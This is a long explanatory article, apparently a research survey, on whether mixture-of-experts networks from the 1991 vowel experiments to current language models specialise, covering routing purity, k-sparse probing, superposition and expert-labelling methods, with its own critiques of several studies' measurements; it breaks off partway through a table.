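Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

The modularity score Q is 0 when every possible connection between the modules exists, and it approaches 0.5 as those connections are removed. With a tenth of them in place, Q is 0.41, which researchers would normally call very modular.

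They measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a classifier to identify each digit from each module's activity, silenced one module at a time to see which digit the system could no longer identify, and held one digit fixed while varying the other to see how similar a module's activity stayed. By all three measures, specialisation was weak even at Q above 0.4, and rose sharply only when almost no connections were left. With more than a few connections, each module also represented the other's digit, although the task did not require it.

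Other changes to the setup strongly affected specialisation. It disappeared when the two digits were often the same, because each could be guessed from the other. It was stronger when the two modules received letters from separate sets. When both modules received both pictures, they specialised only if they were so small that one module could not recognise both digits.

Modules that competed to give the final answer specialised less than modules that fed a shared output, which seems to contradict the 1991 paper. This is probably because the tasks differ. Competition suits the vowel experiment because one expert can handle a whole case, but every case in the digit task involves both digits, so the winning module needs information about both. Béna and Goodman found that one module often ended up making the decision while the other supplied context. They note that this is also a kind of specialisation,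 though their measures do not detect it.

Specialisation also changed within a single run. If one picture appeared before the other, both modules began to represent its digit. When the second picture appeared, its own module switched to representing the new digit. Specialisation then faded as the modules exchanged information. A fixed description of either module would have been wrong for part of the run.

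### Eight languages and a reference router

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) ran the test closest to current language models. They trained small transformers on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, such as German, Thai and Hebrew. The standard model has one mixture-of-experts layer with 32 experts, 4 of which run on each token, so every language could have four experts to itself.

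Falke and colleagues first tested whether this division was useful by building a reference router that restricts each language to its own four experts. Applying it to every token gave worse predictions than learned routing, because digits, punctuation and many names occur in all eight languages and restricting them to one language's experts does harm. They therefore trained a small classifier to guess the language from a single token, and applied the restriction only to the half of the tokens it classified most confidently. This version predicted text better than every learned router they tested. As in the digit experiments, training had failed to find a division that did better on the training objective.

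They measured specialisation by routing purity, which is the largest share of an expert's tokens that come from any one language, averaged over experts. An expert that receives 70% Thai tokens scores 0.7, and one that receives equal numbers of tokens from all eight languages scores 0.125. They also measured how evenly the model used its experts, as Σ min(fᵢ, 1/E), where fᵢ is expert i's fraction of the tokens and E is the number of experts. Four experts with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the tokens score 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8.

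Across 98 configurations, purity depended less on the method of load balancing than on its scope, the number of text sequences over which the load has to be even. Each sequence had 8,192 tokens in one language. If the load must be even within every sequence, the router has to spread a Thai article over all 32 experts, so none of them can specialise in Thai. If the load only has to be even over 64 sequences, the router can send Thai articles mainly to a few experts and send those experts little of the other text. A wider scope allowed both purer and more even routing. Models that did better on a combined measure of purity and evenness also tended to predict the test text better, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between that measure and the prediction error.

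However, separating scripts is easy for a router. The small classifier got 79% of tokens right without any context. Purity also treats the four experts for a language as interchangeable, so it doesn't measure how they divide that language among themselves. In a version with eight layers, half of them with experts, purity was low in the first expert layer and highest in the last.

Falke and colleagues repeated the comparison of scopes on an ordinary mixture of training text, using a model with 9.6 billion parameters. A wider scope again gave better predictions, especially on mathematical and scientific text, but made no difference to how evenly the load was spread across experts. The researchers attribute the gain to better specialisation. This is plausible, but purity cannot be measured to check it, because ordinary text has no agreed domains.

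### When does separation produce specialisation?

Separate parameters were never enough by themselves to make modules divide a task sensibly. The clearest successes, with vowels and leaves, came from data that fell into distinct groups and from training that compared each expert with the target individually. The experts were also weak. In the vowel task, each could draw only a straight line, which cannot separate four vowels, so no single expert could take over the whole task. *Beyond Parameter Count* (2024) reports similar evidence from a test on handwritten digits. Specialisation was stronger when the same total number of expert parameters was split among 16 experts rather than 4, making each expert smaller.

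Limits on communication have a similar effect, but the digit-pair experiment suggests they have to be severe. Communication in transformers is far less limited, because every expert reads from and adds to the residual stream.

The gate also needs suitable information. This condition is the least reliable, since the gates in the experiment with artificial rules received the correct label and still divided the rules badly. When there are many experts, some pressure to keep all of them in training seems necessary. This pressure is meant to protect specialisation, but it prevents specialisation when it applies to very short stretches of text.

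Even when all of this holds, the network learns a division that reduces error, and several divisions may do so. Networks have divided the same vowels by tongue position in one case and by type of speaker in another.

### What changed between 1991 and language models

The name has stayed the same, but four features of the design have changed:

| Feature | 1991 | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
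| What the gate routes | A whole case, such as one recorded vowel | Each token, again at every mixture-of-experts layer |
| Where the experts are | One set, whose outputs are answers | A set in every layer or every few layers, whose outputs are updates to the residual stream |
| Unneeded experts | Fall out of use | Stay in use because of load balancing |
| Main aim | Less interference and faster learning | More parameters for the same computation |

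Moving experts inside the network affects interpretability most. In 1991, each expert produced a complete answer that training could compare with the target, whereas an expert in a transformer produces only an update, which has no target of its own and reaches the prediction as part of a sum. In this respect, language models are again trained on the blend error, and two experts that often run together can learn the equivalent of 1.4 and 0.6. Running only a few experts limits how many can cooperate on a token, but still doesn't give each one a separate target.

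The inputs are also harder to picture. *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), a survey, says that researchers usually interpreted a classical expert as covering a region of the input space, whereas specialisation in deep sparse models emerges among high-dimensional internal representations. When the inputs were two formants, a chart could show each expert's region. Routing now works token by token, so an expert might handle only one kind of word, and researchers have to measure whether experts in language models specialise by topic, word or task.

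Load balancing removes information that the early systems provided. When only two or three of eight experts stayed in use, that number indicated how many parts the task had for experts of that kind. Krishnamurthy and colleagues object that balancing uses every available expert even when the task does not need them all. Balancing can also split natural groups or combine them. Suppose each token goes to one of ten experts, and each expert must process a tenth of the tokens. If 30% of the tokens are computer code, at least three experts have to process code, while a subject that makes up 2% of the tokens has to share an expert with something else.

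Engineers often balance loads more strictly than learning requires, for the sake of efficiency. Falke and colleagues point out that keeping every expert trained only requires that each gets enough tokens over the whole of training, whereas keeping the processors busy requires nearly equal loads in every small batch. Some systems also set a maximum load per expert, and tokens above the limit skip the experts altogether. In the eight-language test, the highest purity that any configuration reached fell as this limit became stricter.

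## Are the neurons inside experts easier to read than those of dense models?

An expert that handles both computer code and recipes could still consist of neurons that each respond to one thing. A person could then describe the model neuron by neuron, even if no expert had a clear role as a whole. Theory offers a reason to expect sparse routing to produce such neurons, but also reasons to doubt that it will.

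### Rare features can have neurons of their own

A dense model computes every neuron on every token. A neuron reserved for genetics would be inactive on nearly all text but still take processor time, so it is more efficient for genetics to share neurons with other rare subjects. A mixture-of-experts model computes a neuron only when the router selects its expert.

OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, has 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each in every layer. It selects eight experts for each token, so it runs 8,192 of the layer's 65,536 neurons. The dense model OLMo-1B has only 8,192 neurons per layer and runs all of them on every token. OLMoE can therefore give a larger number of rare features their own neurons while using about the same compute per token.

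Routing also limits which features can interfere with each other. If each token goes to one expert, and the router sends chess and genetics to different experts, the two experts' neurons never run on the same token. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) make both arguments in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, and credit the one about compute to Elhage and colleagues (2022).

### Reasons for doubt

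Features that seldom occur together can share neurons with little interference, so how easy an expert's neurons are to read depends a lot on which features the expert holds. If the router sent similar text to the same expert, that expert's features would often occur together and would need separate directions. Lasy and colleagues argue that training instead favours putting unrelated subjects in the same expert, because they interfere less with each other. Load balancing over small batches can add to this mixing by spreading each subject over many experts.

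Their evidence fits this account. They took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. In both models they tested, an expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with about 17 by chance. The features were somewhat related, but each expert still covered many different things.

A model could also use its extra neurons to store more features, packed just as tightly as before.

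Finally, a layer without superposition can still have unreadable neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores chess as (0.7, 0.7) and cookery as (0.7, −0.7). The two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both subjects. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore defines superposition by the directions of features and treats polysemantic neurons as a separate matter.

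### A mixture of experts small enough to inspect

Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether routing reduces superposition, using toy networks with known features. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A number is zero with probability S and otherwise random between 0 and 1. An expert compresses the list x to m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

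The dense network has a single, larger W in place of the experts and router. Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. Its length is about 1 if the network stores the feature fully and 0 if it ignores it, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly counts the stored features:

features per dimension = (sum of squared lengths) / m

A value above 1 indicates superposition. For a mixture, the researchers average this over the experts, weighted by how much the router uses each.

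Every network received 100 features and had 20 dimensions in total. The dense network stored the most features per dimension. In the mixtures, which split the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, this figure fell as the number of experts rose. But the dense network also reconstructed its input more accurately at every level of sparsity, so the mixtures had less superposition at least partly because they stored fewer features. The mixtures ran 25%, 20% and 25% of their experts respectively, so this comparison varied the number of experts but hardly changed the routing sparsity.

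Another problem is that the formula for the average divides by k, the number of experts that run. This is correct if the experts' weights add up to k, but the paper also describes them as the router's renormalised weights, which add up to 1. If the researchers used those, the division alone would halve the result for the network with 10 experts (k = 2) and cut it to a fifth for the one with 20 (k = 5).

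Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean "with little superposition", and say explicitly that features need not line up with neurons. Their results are therefore about superposition and don't show whether individual neurons are readable.

They also looked for phase changes. As a feature becomes rarer or more important, a dense toy network switches abruptly between ignoring it and either storing it in superposition or giving it its own dimension. In mixtures with two or three features and one active expert, most of these transitions were gradual. In several setups, values of S between about 0.48 and 0.7 produced an irregular mix of all three outcomes. Experts generally stored features more cleanly than the dense networks did, but each added expert also added capacity in these experiments, which could explain the improvement.

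The router's starting values strongly affected what the experts stored. The researchers tested networks with 20 features and 4 experts. When they set the router so that each expert began with one feature, each expert stored that feature cleanly, and no other. When each expert began with five random features, it stored only the most important one or few cleanly. When all features were equally important, the experts put all of them in superposition.

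In a larger test with ordinary random starting values, 461 of 1,000 experts stored no feature cleanly, although each had ten dimensions. Assigning features to experts at the start reduced that number to 335. Engineers could not easily use this method in a language model, because they would need a list of its features before training.

In theory, a mixture can avoid superposition completely by having one expert for every combination of features that can occur. With 100 features, of which up to 10 are active at once, that would take about 17 trillion experts. Chaudhari and colleagues are unsure whether their practical results carry over to large models. The features in their experiments are independent random numbers, which the networks only have to copy. An expert in a language model has to compute something new for later layers to use.

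### Detecting a concept with k neurons

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers cannot count features per dimension there. They can, however, choose a concept themselves and measure how many neurons it takes to detect it. This method, k-sparse probing, limits an ordinary probe to k neurons. Once researchers have recorded activations on tokens with and without the concept, they follow four steps:

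1. For each neuron, calculate the difference between its average activation on the two groups.
2. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences.
3. Train the classifier on those k values alone.
4. Test it on tokens that it was not trained on.

The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the concept) with recall (the share of tokens with the concept that the classifier flags). F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

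Suppose the concept is French, and the test set has 150 French tokens and 150 English ones, 50 each from recipes, contracts and football reports. In network A, one neuron fires on French and nothing else. In network B, three neurons all fire on French, but each also fires on two of the English types:

- neuron 1 on recipes and contracts;
- neuron 2 on contracts and football;
- neuron 3 on football and recipes.

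Neuron 1 of network B flags 250 tokens, of which 150 are French. Its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.75. A classifier that requires neurons 1 and 2 to fire together still mislabels contracts as French, whereas all three neurons fire together only on French.

| Neurons used | F1 in network A | F1 in network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

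A low score with one neuron that rises as k grows is therefore a sign that the concept is spread over several neurons.

A perfect score with one neuron does not rule out that the neuron also responds to things outside the test set. If the neuron in network A also fired on genetics, this test would miss it, because the test set contains no genetics. Shi and colleagues describe real cases from the 2023 work that introduced the method. In early layers, a single neuron could distinguish a compound word from phrases that shared one of its tokens, but it also responded to unrelated phrases.

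A neuron that detects a feature well may still have little effect on the model's predictions, a caveat that applies to any probe. Switching off one neuron that detects French text raised the loss (the prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

### Twelve language models compared

Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probing to compare six mixtures of experts with six dense models. They chose 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 from LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), 20 from computer code, and 10 about the form of a token, such as whether it contains a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without.

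They probed every layer of each dense model and every expert in every layer of each mixture, with k from 1 to 64, and reported the best score for each concept. They generally paired a mixture with a dense model that had a similar number of active parameters.

The mixture-of-experts models scored higher on nearly every concept. The gap was largest at k = 1, where experts often had nearly perfect scores. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also clearly beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many. Because the two models have similar total parameter counts, Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing explains the gap better than total size does.

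Herbst and colleagues also found that mixtures with sparser routing tended to score higher. Mixtral 8×7B, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. In a summary for general readers, they say that the industry's move towards sparser routing is making AI "more transparent by design". The neuron results led them to treat whole experts as units that people can describe in words.

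### The router filters the test

The comparison tests the two kinds of model differently. A dense layer's probe has to classify all the tokens for a concept, while an expert's probe covers only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. Restricting the probe this way is reasonable for studying one expert, whose neurons never run on other tokens, but it makes the scores hard to compare across architectures.

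In the example above, suppose the neurons of network B belong to an expert, and the router sends it all 150 French tokens but only five of each English type. Neuron 1 still fires on French and two English types, but 150 of the 160 tokens it flags are now French, so its F1 rises from 0.75 to 0.97. A classifier that labeled every token French would score 0.95. The router's filtering can also make the test harder, for instance if an expert receives French, Spanish and Italian but little English. The balance of tokens after filtering would show whether the test became easier or harder, but the paper and its appendices do not report it.

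Reporting only the best score also favors OLMoE. At a given k, each concept gets 32 attempts in OLMo-7B, one per layer, but 1,024 in OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts. Each expert also receives fewer test tokens, which makes its score noisier, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The paper describes only a training set and a test set, so the researchers apparently picked the best expert using the same scores they reported.

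A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose every probe in every model is correct on exactly 80% of tokens in the long run, routing is even, and the probes' errors are independent. The best result in each model would then be about as follows:

| Model | Probes per concept | Test tokens per probe | Expected best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
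| Mixtral 8×7B | 256 | 312 | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

The reported pattern, including the trend towards sparser models, could therefore appear even if all the models' neurons were equally clear. The real bias is probably smaller, because probes in one model tend to make similar mistakes and an expert suited to a concept usually receives more of that concept's tokens. The bias could also explain only part of the gap.

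Mixtral and Qwen3 differ in other ways too. Mixtral's experts have 14,336 neurons each, compared with 768 in Qwen3's. Herbst and colleagues also ran Mixtral at reduced numerical precision to save memory.

The appendices add more pairs of models and define the concepts, but contain no control for the filter or the number of attempts. The paper's baseline of simulated random experts applies only to a separate measure of how specialised whole experts are.

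Without such controls, the results support only the claim that, for most of the 58 concepts, a mixture contains at least one expert with a neuron that detects the concept well among the tokens that expert receives. This could be useful for monitoring one of these concepts, but it is little evidence about how easy a typical neuron is to read.

Three changes would make the test fairer. Researchers could pick the best neuron on one set of tokens and score it on another. They could also divide each dense layer into as many arbitrary groups of neurons as the mixture has experts, and test both models on token sets of the same size and balance. If the gap remained, that would be good evidence that sparse routing makes concepts easier to find in single neurons.

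### Other evidence from 2026

One study, *Mixture of Wide Experts* (November 2026), suggests the opposite. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues trained a dense model and a standard mixture of experts on the same science texts and code, with nearly the same computation per token. They were mainly testing a new design meant to be readable, like the earlier MoE-X and Monet. The standard mixture ran 38 of its 768 experts (5%) for each token, so its routing was even sparser than Qwen3's.

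They studied the coordinates of each layer's update, meaning the individual numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. A language model wrote a description of each coordinate from 20 passages that activated it strongly, then rated from 0 to 1 how well the description fitted 20 new passages. Vague descriptions fit almost anything, so the researchers corrected the rating r using q, the rating of a description borrowed from another coordinate:

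specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

The standard mixture had a higher raw rating than the dense model, at 0.630 against 0.573. However, borrowed descriptions fitted its coordinates almost as well as their own did, with a q of 0.495, compared with 0.317 for the dense model. Its specificity was therefore lower, at 0.268 against 0.375.

The researchers also rotated each update at random, which mixes the coordinates but preserves the information. After this rotation, specificity was 0.289 for the mixture and 0.375 for the dense model. Neither model's own coordinates were easier to describe than arbitrary directions.

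This counts against the idea that sparse routing makes everything in a layer clearer, but it is not a failed replication of Herbst and colleagues, because an expert's neurons could each respond to one thing and still write to many coordinates at once. The comparison also used only one small model of each kind.

Sparse autoencoders could in principle compare the features of both architectures, but the results so far are hard to interpret. Mankash and colleagues trained them on the dense model and the new design, but not on the standard mixture. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained one autoencoder jointly on a five-layer mixture and a dense model with the same number of active parameters. They found 910 features specific to the mixture and 3,226 specific to the dense model, and counted 18,940 as shared.

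The researchers conclude that the mixture's representations are more specialised. But the features found only in the mixture were active more often than shared ones, and the features found only in the dense model were active less often, which would more naturally suggest that the mixture's features were broader. They did not examine what the features meant. Many of the "shared" features also pointed in different directions in the two models, and some pointed in opposite directions.

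Two studies without a dense comparison suggest that features still share neurons inside experts. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained autoencoders with about a million features each on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. In layer 30, 62% of the features had exactly one expert that supplied, on average, at least a fifth of their activation. That is about 5,100 features per expert, but each expert has only 768 neurons. If the features are real, they must share neurons. However, the researchers chose the size of the autoencoder, and Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder's size is not a count of the model's own features.

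Zhou and colleagues compared nine groups of text that differed in subject or format, such as multiple-choice questions. Of the neurons that ranked in the top 6.25% by importance for one group, only 28–40% did so for that group alone. Some of the others may have a single job that is useful everywhere, such as handling punctuation, so importance in several groups does not prove that a neuron is polysemantic.

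A better test would be to run k-sparse probing with the same tokens on the dense model and the standard mixture from Mankash and colleagues. Both models are published, so this would not require training new ones. The mixture's experts have only eight neurons each, so the result might not hold for models with larger experts.

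## Do experts in language models specialise by topic, by word or by task?

An expert as a whole could have a recognisable role even if its individual neurons are hard to interpret. Studying experts instead of neurons would then save a great deal of work, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts containing about 4.7 million neurons. Researchers have long disagreed about what kind of role to look for. For example, an expert that specialises by topic would process the closing bracket of a Java function call as part of a program. One that specialises by word would process closing brackets in any text, and one that specialises by task would process whatever ends a function call.

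### The dispute before 2026

Shazeer and colleagues designed the modern sparse layer in 2017 to make very large networks efficient, and others hoped that its routing would also make them easier to interpret. Early results were discouraging. According to Lasy and colleagues, *ST-MoE* (2022) counted which tokens went to which experts and found that specialisation varied greatly. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) checked whether the model's experts preferred particular sources of text, such as code or scientific papers. It found little difference between sources and concluded that routing follows syntax more than topic. *OpenMoE* (2024) linked routing mainly to the identity of the token. But *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) and *OLMoE* (2025) reported experts that preferred particular subjects.

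Much of this evidence came from counting how often each expert ran on text that people had already sorted by subject. Zhuo and colleagues object that such counts can only test categories chosen in advance, which are usually coarse. The counts also treat every token of a maths problem as mathematics, including any story in the problem. And they count an expert's run on a token in full even if the expert adds almost nothing there.

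Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer. They divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by that source's share of all tokens. If code makes up 10% of all tokens but 25% of an expert's tokens, the ratio is 2.5. If every expert processes the same number of tokens, each runs on an eighth of the total, so the ratio cannot exceed 8. Most ratios were close to 1, which indicates little preference, but some experts strongly preferred code or scientific papers.

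### How much the word decides

If experts specialised purely by word, a table of which experts usually run on which token would predict routing perfectly. Lasy and colleagues built such a table for gpt-oss-20b, and another that also used the previous token. They compared both with classifiers that received sparse-autoencoder features, which can reflect all the preceding text. The scores are F1 values averaged over the experts in a layer:

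| Layer (of 24) | Current token | Current and previous token | Autoencoder features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.79 |

In layer 4, two tokens predict routing almost as well as the features do. In most later layers, context improves the prediction a great deal. Layer 16 is an exception, probably because the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations least accurately there.

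How much the word matters also differs between models. In layer 11 of OLMoE-1B-7B, the current token alone scores 0.56, compared with 0.74 for the features. Researchers using the same method could therefore disagree about whether experts specialise by word if they studied different models, or different layers of one model.

Zhou and colleagues found that their lists of the most important neurons overlapped by 58–74% within a domain, but by only 15–24% between domains. They then repeated the comparison using only the kinds of token that occurred in every domain, so that the subject varied but the words did not. Only 6 to 11 kinds of token qualified, but they made up 9–16% of the text.

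On these shared tokens, the important neurons for different domains overlapped more (48% in OLMoE, up from 24%). But the overlap within domains rose too, so the gap between the two kept 74–91% of its original size across the six models. The same word therefore relies on partly different neurons in a medical text and in a program, which an account based on words alone cannot explain.

### Labels from an expert's strongest passages

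Herbst and colleagues argue that most experts perform narrow tasks, some of them within a single subject, rather than specialising in broad topics or simply processing words. They reached this conclusion by having a language model write a one-sentence label for each expert.

An expert can run on a token and output almost nothing, so the researchers first measured each expert's contribution as the length of its output vector multiplied by its router weight, gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖. For each expert, they selected the 20 passages that contained the largest single contributions. The language model labelled the expert using these passages and the three tokens that the expert promoted most strongly at those points. In a separate step, the model was given the label and 20 new passages, 10 on which this expert was active and 10 on which other experts in the layer were active, and judged which passages fitted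 the label.

They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. Herbst and colleagues sorted the experts into four kinds:

- morphological, such as an expert for chemical and biological word endings;
- syntactic, such as one that continues phrases after "and" or "or";
- semantic, such as one for patents and legal citations;
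- operational, such as one that closes brackets in LaTeX formulas.

Some experts are narrower still. One in Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Another, in layer 14 of OLMoE, specialises in role-playing games. It activates mainly on common connecting words such as "and" and "of", but its updates promote terms such as "dungeon" and "raid". It would therefore look like a word-level expert if judged by the words it receives but a topic expert if judged by the words it promotes, which may explain some of the older disagreement.

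A label can score well without identifying the pattern an expert responds to. One OLMoE expert's label, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", scored 0.88. When Herbst and colleagues examined the expert more closely, they found that it responds to fragments of spelling, such as "iy" and "uru", that are common in such names. It also responds strongly to a passage about the American-style website name GuruFocus.com. The label describes where the fragments usually occur, so a person who relied on it would wrongly expect the expert to specialise in geography or culture.

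Herbst and colleagues also checked whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the output. They chose ten experts from each of three OLMoE layers and created 20 test prompts per expert from its label alone. Each prompt has a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, whose score it should raise. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They ranked the 64 experts in the layer by how much each raised the target word's score.

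In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. First place is good evidence for a label, but a place in the top eight is much weaker evidence. Only eight experts run on each token and the rest contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all will rank in the top eight. On control prompts written for other experts, the labelled expert did not run in 80% of cases. This is roughly what we would expect of any OLMoE expert on unrelated text, since the average expert does not run on 87.5% of tokens. The useful evidence is the contrast with the matched prompts, where the experts ran consistently.

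### Narrow tasks or broad topics?

To compare tasks with topics without relying on labels, Herbst and colleagues grouped the tokens in the model's vocabulary into clusters, using five levels of detail from 10 clusters to 5,000. They then scored how much the clusters each expert promoted differed from those the whole layer promoted. A score of 0 means the proportions are the same, and a score near 1 means the expert promotes tokens that the rest of the layer does not. In OLMoE's late layers, the scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. The role-playing expert, for example, scored 0.42 with 5,000 clusters and 0.11 with 10. They take this as evidence that late experts perform precise tasks rather than represent broad subjects.

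However, finer clusters tend to produce higher scores whatever the experts do, because merging clusters can only hide differences between an expert and its layer. Suppose a layer promotes bees, wasps, cars and lorries equally, while one expert promotes only bees and cars, in equal amounts. The expert looks exactly like its layer if the clusters are insects and vehicles, but it looks specialised if each of the four has its own cluster.

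The broad clusters also correspond poorly to topics. One of the ten consists of word stems such as "analys" and "synth". A biology expert could promote words from several such clusters and so get a low score. The measure does show that late experts promote distinctive sets of tokens, but not whether the tokens in each set are related by task or by topic.

### The same labels on ordinary text

A label based on an expert's strongest passages may poorly describe the other text it processes. An average OLMoE expert processes 12.5% of all tokens. If 1% of tokens came from texts about role-playing games, and a role-playing expert with an average load processed them all, 92% of its tokens would still come from other texts. Loads are uneven in practice, but even an expert with a fifth of the average load would get at least 60% of its tokens from other texts.

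Lasy and colleagues tested the labels on ordinary passages. They used the method of Herbst and colleagues to label experts in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. A language model then judged 100 passages per expert: 15 containing at least one token that the router had sent to the expert, and 85 in which the expert never ran. They compared these labels with a simple list of each expert's 100 most common tokens, and with RouterInterp, their own method:

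| Method | F1 in gpt-oss-20b | F1 in OLMoE-1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels from strongest passages | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

In OLMoE, the labels from the strongest passages did slightly worse than the list of tokens. The labels for 19% of its experts were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

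The two tests differ in difficulty, so these results may be compatible with scores above 0.8. Suppose a label fits 80% of the passages on which its expert is active and wrongly fits 10% of the others. With 10 passages of each kind, its F1 is 0.84. With 15 active passages and 85 others, its F1 drops to 0.68 because there are many more chances for false alarms. If those 15 are ordinary active passages and the label fits only 30% of them, the score falls to 0.32. Lasy and colleagues also told their judging model to reject superficial matches, which makes their test stricter.

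Some of the failures that Herbst and colleagues describe occur because a label covers only part of what an expert does. One OLMoE expert completes words and symbols after a short beginning, such as "jungle" after "j" or the colon in a file path after "C". Because 11 of its 20 strongest passages contained "i.e.", the label described it as an expert for common abbreviations. The label scored 0.46 because all the passages it matched were correct, but it missed most of the others.

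### Experts with several unrelated jobs

RouterInterp starts from the features that cause the router to select an expert. For each expert, it calculates a margin, which is the expert's router score minus the score it must exceed to be selected. In the earlier example, the scores were 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer selected two experts. Expert 2 has a margin of 1, because it would drop out if its score fell below expert 3's 0. Expert 3 has a margin of −1, because its score is 1 below expert 2's. Lasy and colleagues estimate how much each autoencoder feature raises an expert's margin and keep the 45 most useful features.

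For each feature, a language model then receives passages where the feature was active, including some where the expert ran and some where it did not. Comparing the two sets helps the model find the context that matters. The model combines the results into a single description, which may list several unrelated uses.

Lasy and colleagues chose an expert at random from layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b and found that it handles words for injuries (such as "bruised"), code and formal notation, the final parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Other experts combine C++ directives with herbs and spices. They call this pattern superposed specialisation.

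The main quantitative evidence is the count reported earlier. An expert's 20 most predictive features fell into about 11 of 50 groups based on meaning, compared with about 17 by chance. Lasy and colleagues argue that all 20 should fall into one group if each expert had a single coherent domain.

That is a strict definition of a domain, since 50 groups could separate Java from web pages. Counting groups also ignores how an expert's features are distributed among them. An expert with ten features about Java and one in each of ten other groups would clearly have a main subject, yet it would occupy 11 groups. An expert with two features in each of ten groups would occupy only 10, despite having no main subject. The result is good evidence that experts do more than one thing, but weaker evidence that they lack a main subject.

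RouterInterp's descriptions are better than the alternatives but still leave a lot unexplained. In gpt-oss-20b, average precision was 0.47 and average recall 0.64. With 15 relevant passages in 100, that means flagging about 20 and being right about roughly 10. The errors could come from the autoencoder, the description or the judging model. In a small check with 150 passages, two people agreed with each other on 81% of judgements and with the model on 86%, so the judging model is probably not the main source of error.

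### Which expert produces a feature?

RouterInterp explains when an expert runs. An expert might run on many kinds of text but have a large effect on only a few, so Zhuo and colleagues studied what it contributes. They trained sparse autoencoders on the combined output of all the experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. For an active feature, the activation f depends on the layer's output y through a simple formula:

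f = w · y + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in y, and b is a fixed offset. Because y is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs, f splits into one term per expert plus the offset. With two experts,

f = g₁(w · E₁) + g₂(w · E₂) + b

Suppose the router gives the experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their outputs are E₁ = (2, 0) and E₂ = (6, 4). The feature has w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = −0.2. The terms are:

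- expert 1: 0.7 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.7
- expert 2: 0.3 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4) = 1.5
- activation: 0.7 + 1.5 − 0.2 = 2.0

The layer's output, (3.2, 1.2), gives the same activation. Expert 2 received only 30% of the router's weight but supplied 1.5 of the 2.2 units that came from experts, or 68%. The two experts would tie in a count of routing decisions, and expert 1 would come first in a ranking by router weight.

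The split is exact, but turning it into percentages requires a choice about negative terms. Suppose a second feature has w = (0.5, −1) and no offset. Expert 1 contributes 0.7 and expert 2 contributes −0.3, so the activation is 0.4. Zhuo and colleagues ignore negative terms when they calculate shares, so expert 1 gets 100% of the credit even though expert 2 reduced the activation from 0.7 to 0.4. Their reason is that a strong negative contribution can switch a feature off, and their method records only active features. This choice excluded the contributions of between 1.3 and 2.1 of the eight selected experts per active feature, depending on the layer.

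They averaged the shares over 1.5 billion tokens and called an expert dominant for a feature if its average share was at least 20%. An expert that always ran when the feature was active, but contributed only as much as each of the seven experts running with it, would average 12.5%, so dominance requires more than frequent selection. It does not require a majority, since an expert with 25% is a feature's only dominant expert if every other expert stays below 20%.

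In the three layers studied, 57–62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, and 4–14% had none. Individual features therefore tend to come from particular experts, even though eight experts run on every token.

### From Java to Star Wars

To find out what the experts in layer 30 do, Zhuo and colleagues had a language model describe up to 2,000 features that each expert dominates. For four experts, they also measured what share of these descriptions fitted a theme, and compared it with descriptions taken from the other 127 experts:

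| Theme | This expert's features | Other experts' features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
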